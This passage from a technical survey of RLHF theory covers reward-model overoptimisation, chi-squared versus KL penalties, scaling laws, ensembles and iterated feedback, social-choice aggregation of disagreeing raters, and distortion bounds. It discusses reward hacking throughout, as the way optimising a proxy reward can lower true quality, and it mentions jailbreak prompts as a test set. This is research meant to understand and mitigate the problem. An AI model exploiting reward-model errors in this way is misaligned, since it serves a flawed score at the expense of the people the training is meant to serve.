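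An example from Huang and colleagues shows that this difference is not just an artefact of the proofs. The reference model gives a safe answer worth ½ half the time, and gives two risky answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. There is about a 14% chance that neither risky answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse them. If it does, DPO with λ up to 1/(2 log n) gives the worthless answer about half the time or more, while χPO with λ near 1/√n falls short of the safe answer's value by only an amount of order 1/√n. A larger λ prevents DPO's failure in this example but also keeps it closer to the reference model, and Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which DPO fails whatever λ is chosen.

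The chi-squared penalty behind this guarantee holds back rare answers whether the reward model overrates them or they are truly excellent. The best λ depends on the coverage of π*, which is unknown. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound is as loose in practice as those for pessimism. The proof also assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, where the aim is a policy that no other policy beats, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the best policy.

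Another argument for chi-squared penalties starts from correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking for a score that correlates with the true reward under the reference model, but whose optimisation leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the reference model had. If both quantities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model, and their correlation is ρ > 0, then every policy satisfies

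true reward ≥ ( score − √(1 − ρ²) · √(C(π) − 1) ) / ρ

Optimising the score with a penalty on C(π) therefore raises a lower bound on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalty's weight should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.44 for a correlation ρ of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5. In the benchmark environments of *Correlated Proxies*, chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the weight than KL penalties and often led to a higher true reward.

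### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring how true reward changes during training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true reward, known in this literature as the gold reward, and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher score. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against them.

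They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, a is the initial rate of gain and b is the strength of the decline. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it falls back to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6 nats), and it then correctly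 predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before the gold reward declined. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of smaller policies.

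If the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would always rise with the score on average, but by less. With equal variances, it would rise by half as much. A fall in the gold reward therefore needs another cause, and Gao and colleagues point mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward depend on each other, because the reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

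*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula's prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

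In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied the missing formula for the effect of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each one, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M.

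Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. In the simplest case, where every answer is a candidate for every prompt, no method can gain more than

s · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2M) } )

The limit from the KL divergence follows from the change-of-measure inequality. The limit from the data holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is typically no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. This limit is 4.8 standard deviations for 50,000 comparisons and 5.7 for 5 million. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

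For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. But log M alone explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues did not use human raters or train a policy. In their theory, reward models cannot generalise from one answer to another, but real ones clearly do, so the good fit needs a further explanation.

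### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even a reward model that leads the policy in the right direction can improve it very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy, the share of answer pairs a reward model orders correctly, does not determine how fast a policy improves.

If the policy has a separate parameter for each answer and there is no KL penalty, reinforcement learning changes each parameter at the rate

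π(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ )

where r̄ is now the policy's own average score. Suppose one reward model gives three likely answers scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another gives them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both have the same order and so the same accuracy, but the second moves the policy 50 times more slowly at first. Rescaling all the scores would fix this case. It would not help if the second model also gave very different scores to answers that the policy almost never produces, since those would dominate the scale.

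Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's answers, averaged over prompts. They rule out a slow start followed by faster learning, because low variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small as well as the gradient. For policies with a separate parameter for each answer, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model works because it gives a very high score to a single good answer. Since the variance depends on which answers the policy gives, the best reward model for one policy can be poor for another.

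In their main experiment, another reward model again served as the true reward, and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy learned from several reward models on the same scale.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the initial policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
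| True reward, compressed but in the same order | 0.111 | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed version than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

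The advantage of a less accurate reward model is temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. For best-of-n, which doesn't use gradients, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

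### Whether early stopping, ensembles and fresh comparisons suffice

Known remedies include stopping optimisation before output quality declines, combining several reward models, and asking raters about the policy's new answers. Each has evidence behind it.

Stopping optimisation early can prevent the true reward from declining, provided one knows when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping rule from a limit on how far the learned reward can differ in direction from the true one. In tests on simulated environments, the rule prevented a decline in every case. But it has to allow for the worst true reward within that limit, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. For language models, nobody observes the true reward, so finding its peak requires new human judgements. A KL penalty may have much the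 same effect as stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

Ensembles help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models score the rare answer, and one gives it a 10 while the other four give it a 0. The average score is 2, and with λ = 1 the policy gives that answer 0.07% of the time instead of 69%. Taking the lowest of the five scores removes the error. If all five overscore the answer by 10, neither method changes anything.

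*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed optimising against a conservative combination of several reward models, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that such combinations can reduce overoptimisation substantially, particularly when labels are noisy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found in experiments that ensembles work better if their members come from separate pretraining runs than if they differ only in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not eliminate the problem, because all the members shared some errors, as one would expect of reward models trained on the same comparisons.

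Fresh comparisons address the shift in answers directly. In the rare-answer example, 5,000 comparisons of the reference model's answers would include the overscored one about once. After training with λ = 1, the policy gives it 69% of the time, so a few new comparisons would expose it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, splitting the optimisation into k rounds with a new reward model each time raises the final gold reward by

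b · d · log k

Going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, but going from three to four adds only 0.29·b·d.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small policy, even smaller reward models and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The gains shrank, as the formula suggests, and for most variants they had largely faded after three rounds. Every variant still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

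The details of the procedure made a large difference. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the scores of successive reward models was no better than using the latest one alone when the models were smallest, but ensembles improved considerably with larger models. Restarting the policy from the reference model each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had already overoptimised did not recover, even with a better reward model.

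All these tests of fresh comparisons used a gold reward model that scores new kinds of answers as reliably as old ones. Human raters may be less reliable on new kinds. If a new kind of answer misleads them as well as the reward model, each round of comparisons will train the next reward model to make the same mistake.

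## Whether one reward can represent raters who disagree

The guarantees so far assume that one true reward underlies every comparison. In practice, developers pool comparisons from many raters, and the reward model receives the prompt and the answers but no record of who judged them. If raters want different things, there is no single true reward to recover. Maximum likelihood still produces a reward function, but the fitting works as a voting rule, with raters as the voters and answers as the candidates.

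### How reward fitting counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule it is. Let p(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z. Suppose that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair appears equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any reward. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which means that for every answer y

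Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ p(y, z)

where both sums run over the other answers z. The left side adds up the win rates that the reward model predicts for y, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. Fitting makes these totals match, even if none of the individual win rates do. An answer with a higher reward also has a higher predicted total, because the model predicts that it does better against every other answer. Its actual total must therefore be higher too, so the fitted reward ranks answers by their summed win rates.

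This ranking is the Borda count, in which voters give a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. A candidate's average points per ballot equal the sum of its win rates against each rival.

Suppose that 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Actual win rates | Summed win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 1.02 | 0 |
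| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 0.49 | −0.80 |

Most raters prefer A to each of the other answers, but the reward model ranks B first. It predicts that raters will prefer B to A 67% of the time, when slightly less than half do. If the reference model is equally likely to give each answer, the optimal policy gives B 58% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.1.

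The result depends on which pairs raters see. If both answers in each comparison are independent draws from one distribution, the same argument shows that the reward model ranks answers by their win rate against a draw from that distribution, counting a draw of the same answer as half a win. IPO optimises this win rate directly. In the example, B then gets a higher reward than A only if C makes up more than 2% of the draws, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B. A developer who collected comparisons from a better model, which rarely produced C, could get the opposite result from the same raters.

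Under other sampling schemes, the reward model's ranking can differ from the Borda ranking. If raters never compare B with C, the model can match A's 51% win rate against each of them exactly by giving A the highest reward and B and C equal rewards, although everyone prefers B to C.

### Whether the majority's favourite should win

B has a good case for being ranked first, because every rater places it first or second, whereas 49% place A last. If each rater gets a utility of 1 from their favourite answer, ½ from the middle one and 0 from the worst, the average utility is 0.51 for A and about 0.75 for B. A majority vote between A and B ignores how far apart they are in each rater's ranking, but the Borda count takes this into account.

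One objection to the Borda count is that most raters prefer A to B. Social choice theorists call A the Condorcet winner because it beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, and they call a rule Condorcet consistent if it always puts such a candidate first. The Borda count is not Condorcet consistent. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 51% pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the summed win rates would be 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, and A would win.

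No voting rule is free of such problems. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces modern social choice theory to the impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proved that, with at least three options, a rule that turns any collection of individual rankings into a group ranking cannot meet three conditions at once: it respects every unanimous preference, no one person is a dictator, and the group's order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two. The Borda count violates the third condition, so C can affect the order of A and B. Showing that RLHF violates a desirable condition is therefore a weak criticism unless the critic explains why that condition matters more than the ones an alternative would violate.

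The Borda count doesn't maximise average utility either. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which 60% of raters value answer X at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values Z at 2. X has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for Y, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But Y's win rates against the other two answers add up to 1.3 and X's add up to 1.2, so Y gets the highest reward.

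No method of fitting comparisons can fix this in general. Suppose that half the raters gain 3 from one answer instead of another and half lose 1, or else that half gain 1 and half lose 3. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, but the average effect is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, however, that the fitted reward ranks answers by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from a mild technical condition. These conditions do not all hold when an answer matters a great deal to a few people. In their example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants find information about grants for low-income students slightly unhelpful, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which seriously harms the minority who need it.

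Raters can also disagree because they had different instructions. In a public data set from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined one for 25%. Almost any way of pooling the two standards might give a figure in between, so the result shows that the conflict matters but doesn't specifically test the Borda count. In a separate simulation, where the researchers knew every utility, the learned rewards followed the Borda count closely.

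They propose a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer, with a wider range where raters disagree. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

### When majorities form a cycle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Each answer's win rates against the other two sum to 1, so the reward model gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

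*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025; accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) proves that, if no vote is tied, a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair of answers exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Agreement here means only that the answer most raters prefer has the higher reward, so the result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. In a cycle, each answer's reward would have to be higher than the next one's, and the last answer's higher than the first's, which is impossible. If there is no cycle, the majorities put the answers in a single order, and any rewards that follow this order agree with them.

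Maximum likelihood may not find such a reward even when one exists. In the 51/49 example, the majority preferences contain no cycle, and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would agree with all of them, but maximum likelihood gives B the highest reward.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. In their ranking model, raters follow Luce's rule, with a positive weight for each answer. For a panel of at least three raters and n answers with weights between fixed limits, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

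1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ n)

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of raters and the limits on the weights. The paper concludes that reward models are "fundamentally incapable of fully capturing human preferences" and favours Nash learning, which works from pairwise win rates without a reward function.

That conclusion is stronger than the ranking model supports. Pairwise choices under Luce's rule follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward can represent the whole population's win rates exactly. If the weights differ, the population's majority preferences contain no cycles. Cycles arise because the majority on a small panel can differ by chance from the majority in the population. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three raters produces a cycle about 2.5% of the time, but a panel of 101 does so less than once in 1,000. If all the weights are equal, the population is evenly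 split on every pair, so there are no majorities for a reward to misrepresent.

The theorem also counts a single cycle anywhere among the answers as a failure. When three raters rank answers at random, the majority preferences among any three answers have a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. Nine answers contain 84 sets of three, so on average about 4.7 of those sets form cycles, while the majorities are consistent in the other 94%.

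Liu and colleagues estimate that, for a whole population, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle. This estimate treats every division as equally likely, but real raters agree on many things, for instance that nonsense is worse than sense. They cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real data, but their own figures for how often cycles occur come from models and simulations. Measuring the rate for language model answers would require many raters per pair, because small panels produce cycles by chance.

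### When the reward model overrules everyone

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has a higher summed win rate, so a reward model that can represent any ranking will rank it higher. Social choice theorists call this respect for unanimous preferences Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can fail when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, which is an assumption of many of the theorems about sample size.

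A small example based on their construction has four answers with two features each. Two thirds of raters give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the other third give them −1 and 0. Raters make no errors and compare every pair equally often.

| Answer | Features | Utility to two thirds of raters | Utility to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
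| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R* | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Every rater prefers R* to R, but the reward model scores R higher. The model has only two weights, and the other five comparisons, on which raters disagree, involve much larger differences in features. R and R* are so alike that the model predicts a roughly even split between them whatever the weights are, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget: disagreement keeps the weights small, and the comparisons with large or common differences have the most influence on how the fit sets them.

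Ge and colleagues prove that every loss in a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate Pareto optimality in this way. These losses can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to reproduce the majority's order of all the answers whenever there is one and the reward model can represent it. In the example, the weights 1 and 3 would give the majority's order, but fitting the model does not produce it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the original proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that the theorem holds once it is corrected.

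The mistake in this example barely affects the policy, because the gap between R and R* is only 0.002. The construction also works only when the two answers are nearly identical. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of unanimity, but it does not show that serious violations are common.

A larger reward model does not restore the guarantee of Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. A more flexible model may fix a particular example, but others remain. For linear rewards, they recover Pareto optimality, under further assumptions, by choosing comparisons so that the differences between the compared answers' features all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Pairwise majority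 consistency can fail even then. Such data would also be hard to collect, because developers cannot freely choose the features of the answers a model writes.

Hollender and Kraiczy also observe that the raters in a large group rarely all agree. They think Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that is worse on every principle should not get the higher reward.

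Some rules satisfy the axioms by design. Ge and colleagues propose one that fills a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer that beats the most others by majority vote, chosen from those that a linear reward can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, provided that a linear reward can represent each rater's own ranking. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical tool and do not claim that it outperforms existing RLHF.

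Nasipuri and colleagues drop that condition and add a separate correction to each answer's linear reward, keeping the total correction as small as possible. New answers have no correction, so only the linear part can be used to train a policy. A second version therefore also penalises violations by the linear part alone. On a data set that records each annotator's labels, it produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

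### What one label per pair guarantees

Developers seldom pay several raters to judge the same pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why RLHF works well despite violating so many axioms. If each pair has exactly one label, every recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, and an answer's summed win rate is the number of rivals it beat. An answer that beat every rival has the highest total, so it gets the highest reward. The paper proves that reward fitting is then Condorcet consistent, and that it reproduces the order of all the answers if the labels contain no cycle. Like the Borda result, this assumes a reward model that can give each answer any reward. Developers also need to regularise the fit to keep the rewards finite.

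The guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which can differ from what most raters prefer. In the 51/49 example, suppose that an independently chosen rater labels each pair. A beats B with probability 51% and beats C with probability 51%, while B always beats C. There are three possible outcomes:

- A beats both rivals 26% of the time, and the reward model puts A first.
- B beats both rivals 49% of the time, and the reward model puts B first.
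- The labels form a cycle 25% of the time, and all three answers get the same reward.

So the answer that wins every majority vote comes first only about a quarter of the time. If one rater ranks all the answers to a prompt, as in InstructGPT's training, A comes first 51% of the time and no cycle can occur. But Condorcet consistency then means only that the reward model agrees with that rater.

Even this much holds only if each prompt is treated separately. Suppose that 10,000 prompts offer the same kind of choice, such as between a blunt answer, a tactful one and a vague one, and that each pair of answers has one label. A reward model that generalises across these prompts effectively pools their labels. It learns that blunt answers beat tactful ones 51% of the time, and the summed win rates are again close to 1.02, 1.49 and 0.49. The model therefore ranks answers by Borda count again once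 it generalises, which developers need it to do.

For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose Copeland RLHF, which replaces each pair's labels with a single label for the majority's choice and then fits the reward model as usual. An answer's total is now the number of rivals it beats in a majority vote, which is its score under Copeland's voting rule. In the example, A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that when every rater ranks all the answers, this variant satisfies Pareto optimality, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. However, Ge and colleagues show that with linear rewards, a loss based on majority labels keeps pairwise majority consistency but can violate Pareto optimality.

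The variant needs far more labels, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. If 70% of the population prefers one answer, a majority vote of 15 raters picks it about 95% of the time. In the example where 51% prefer A to B, the same reliability would take about 6,800 raters. The variant also treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so in that example a policy optimised with a weak KL penalty would nearly always give A, which almost half the raters like least.

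### How much of the misfit comes from disagreement

A poor fit can also have a simpler cause. A reward model computes its score from features of the answer, so it must give two answers the same reward if their features are identical. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this problem from disagreement among raters. They start from the excess loss, which is how much worse the reward model predicts raters' choices than a model that knew every pooled win rate. For each pair of answers, let p be the pooled win rate, p̃ the average of p over all pairs with the same features, and q the win rate that the reward model predicts. Then

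excess loss = E[ KL(p ‖ p̃) ] + E[ KL(p̃ ‖ q) ]

where each KL divergence compares the outcomes of a single choice with the two stated probabilities. The term with p and p̃, called the embedding loss, measures the information that the features discard. The term with p̃ and q, called the agreement cost, measures how badly a single reward fits the win rates that remain visible. The split is exact because p̃ is an average of p.

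Their example uses the earlier cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The answers have the binary features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that uses both features can tell the three answers apart, so it has no embedding loss. It still cannot represent the cycle, and its best fit predicts an even split for every pair. A model that uses only the first feature treats A and C as the same answer. Since B loses to A as often as it beats C, its average win rate against that merged answer is 50%. Equal rewards fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero.

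| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The extra feature moves the loss from one column to the other without changing the total. Dong and colleagues prove more generally that, as features become richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. But if the richer features include the old ones, the lowest achievable total cannot rise, because the model can ignore the additions.

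They tested the split on three sets of human preferences: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). On all three, using more features reduced the embedding loss and increased the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, though this pattern was less certain on MT-Bench. When each larger feature set contains the smaller ones, such a minimum must come from how the reward was fitted, not because adding features unavoidably raises the total. In the tests of DPO, for instance, they kept the policy fixed instead of refitting it for each number of features.

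Dong and colleagues also simulated ten rounds of shifting the policy towards high-reward answers and then refitting the reward model. The total excess loss rose over the rounds. Their theory does not guarantee that training features and rewards jointly will reduce either part of this loss.

The agreement cost can be high even when majorities do not form a cycle. The 51/49 example has no cycle, but its agreement cost is about 0.075 on the same scale, twice that of the cycle, because no set of rewards can match two nearly even votes and a unanimous one. The MT-Bench results therefore suggest that a single reward fits people's pooled judgements of chatbots imperfectly, but they do not measure how often those judgements form a Condorcet cycle. Where only a few people judged each pair, chance differences in the recorded win rates would also add to the agreement cost.

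## How much average user satisfaction a single reward loses

The answer that wins most of the raters' votes may not be the one that satisfies users most on average. Suppose that 10% of users gain 1 unit of utility from getting answer X instead of answer Y, and the other 90% lose 0.05. X is then better by 0.055 units on average. With a rater sharpness of β = 5, the 10% choose X 99.3% of the time and the 90% choose it 43.8% of the time, so X wins only 49.3% of comparisons overall. RLHF therefore gives Y the higher reward, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this.

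The small group has 20 times as much at stake, but its choices are only 8 times as far from an even split, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap in utility grows. Choices by less consistent raters would reveal more about the size of that gap. With β = 1, X would win 51.2% of comparisons, and RLHF would favor X.

### What distortion measures

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the user's own utilities and the same β for everyone. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

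In the example, suppose the small group values X at 1 and Y at 0, while everyone else values X at 0 and Y at 0.05. The average utilities are 0.100 for X and 0.045 for Y, so choosing Y reduces average utility by a factor of 2.2. If everyone else instead valued X at 0.95 and Y at 1, their choice probabilities would be the same, but the averages would be 0.955 and 0.900, a factor of only 1.06. Comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Distortion measures the worst case, so high distortion comes from cases in which most users get little from any available answer.

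### The loss that no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For sharp raters this is about β/2. The proof uses a population much like the one in the example. If the small group makes up 11.2% of users instead of 10%, X and Y tie exactly. If we then add many more answers that each user values exactly as much as Y, every pair ties, so the comparisons look like coin tosses and no method can identify X from them. Yet X has an average utility of 0.112, about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

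If users supply several comparisons each, a method could look for patterns in each person's choices. But the lower bound still applies to RLHF and to any other method that assigns a probability of at most 1/m to an answer that loses the majority vote against every other answer, where m is the number of possible answers.

Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most D(β)², and at least about β when raters reliably choose the answer they prefer (large β).

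| Rater sharpness β | Chance of choosing a worthless answer over an ideal one | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest that users might choose the worthless answer 1% of the time. That would make β about 4.6 and D(β) about 2.34, a value they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

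### How a KL limit can make RLHF worse

Gölz and colleagues model the KL penalty as a limit on the KL divergence, and show that a policy trained with the penalty is optimal under a suitable limit. They compare the learned policy with the best policy within the same limit. Under this comparison, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and DPO has the same distortion in their setting.

The following example, based on their construction, uses β = 5.

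| Answer | Utility to 97% of users | Utility to 3% of users | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Suppose C appears in the data 1,000 times as often as A or B, so nearly all the informative comparisons are against C. B does slightly better than A in these comparisons, so it gets a slightly higher reward. The reference model gives A and B about half the time each, and C with probability 10^−50. A KL limit of log 2, or 0.69 nats, lets the policy move all its probability to A or to B but prevents it from giving C often. The RLHF policy gives B about 96% of the time, for an average utility of 0.037. The best policy within the limit gives A and achieves 0.194, about five times as much.

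With sharper raters, a smaller minority is enough to put B ahead. At β = 10, a minority of 0.02% can cause a roughly 500-fold loss. If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, the loss has no upper limit, even for a fixed β.

### When the comparisons match the starting model

Gölz and colleagues noted that their exponential bound relies on a large difference between the answers raters compare and the answers the reference model gives. They left open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that if the compared answers come from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is of order β, which is optimal up to a constant factor. It also shows that when there is a mismatch, the distortion grows in proportion to β times the logarithm of the mismatch, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range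 of KL penalties. The mismatch is the largest ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference model.

Because of the logarithm, ordinary mismatches cause limited losses. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and the mismatch in the example is extreme. If the reference model instead gave C once in a million times, the same rewards and KL limit would lead RLHF to give C about 7% of the time and A about 39%, and the loss would be a factor of 1.3 instead of five.

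Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. Clipping can help because the reward model may get the order of two answers wrong when both usually lose to a third. In the example, A and B score 3.4 and 3.3 below C. If the developer raised every score more than 3 below C's to exactly 3 below, A and B would have equal rewards, and RLHF would no longer favour B. Clipping would also erase the difference between A and B if their order were correct. Gölz and colleagues' bounds apply to RLHF with unclipped rewards, so the favourable result covers a slightly different procedure.

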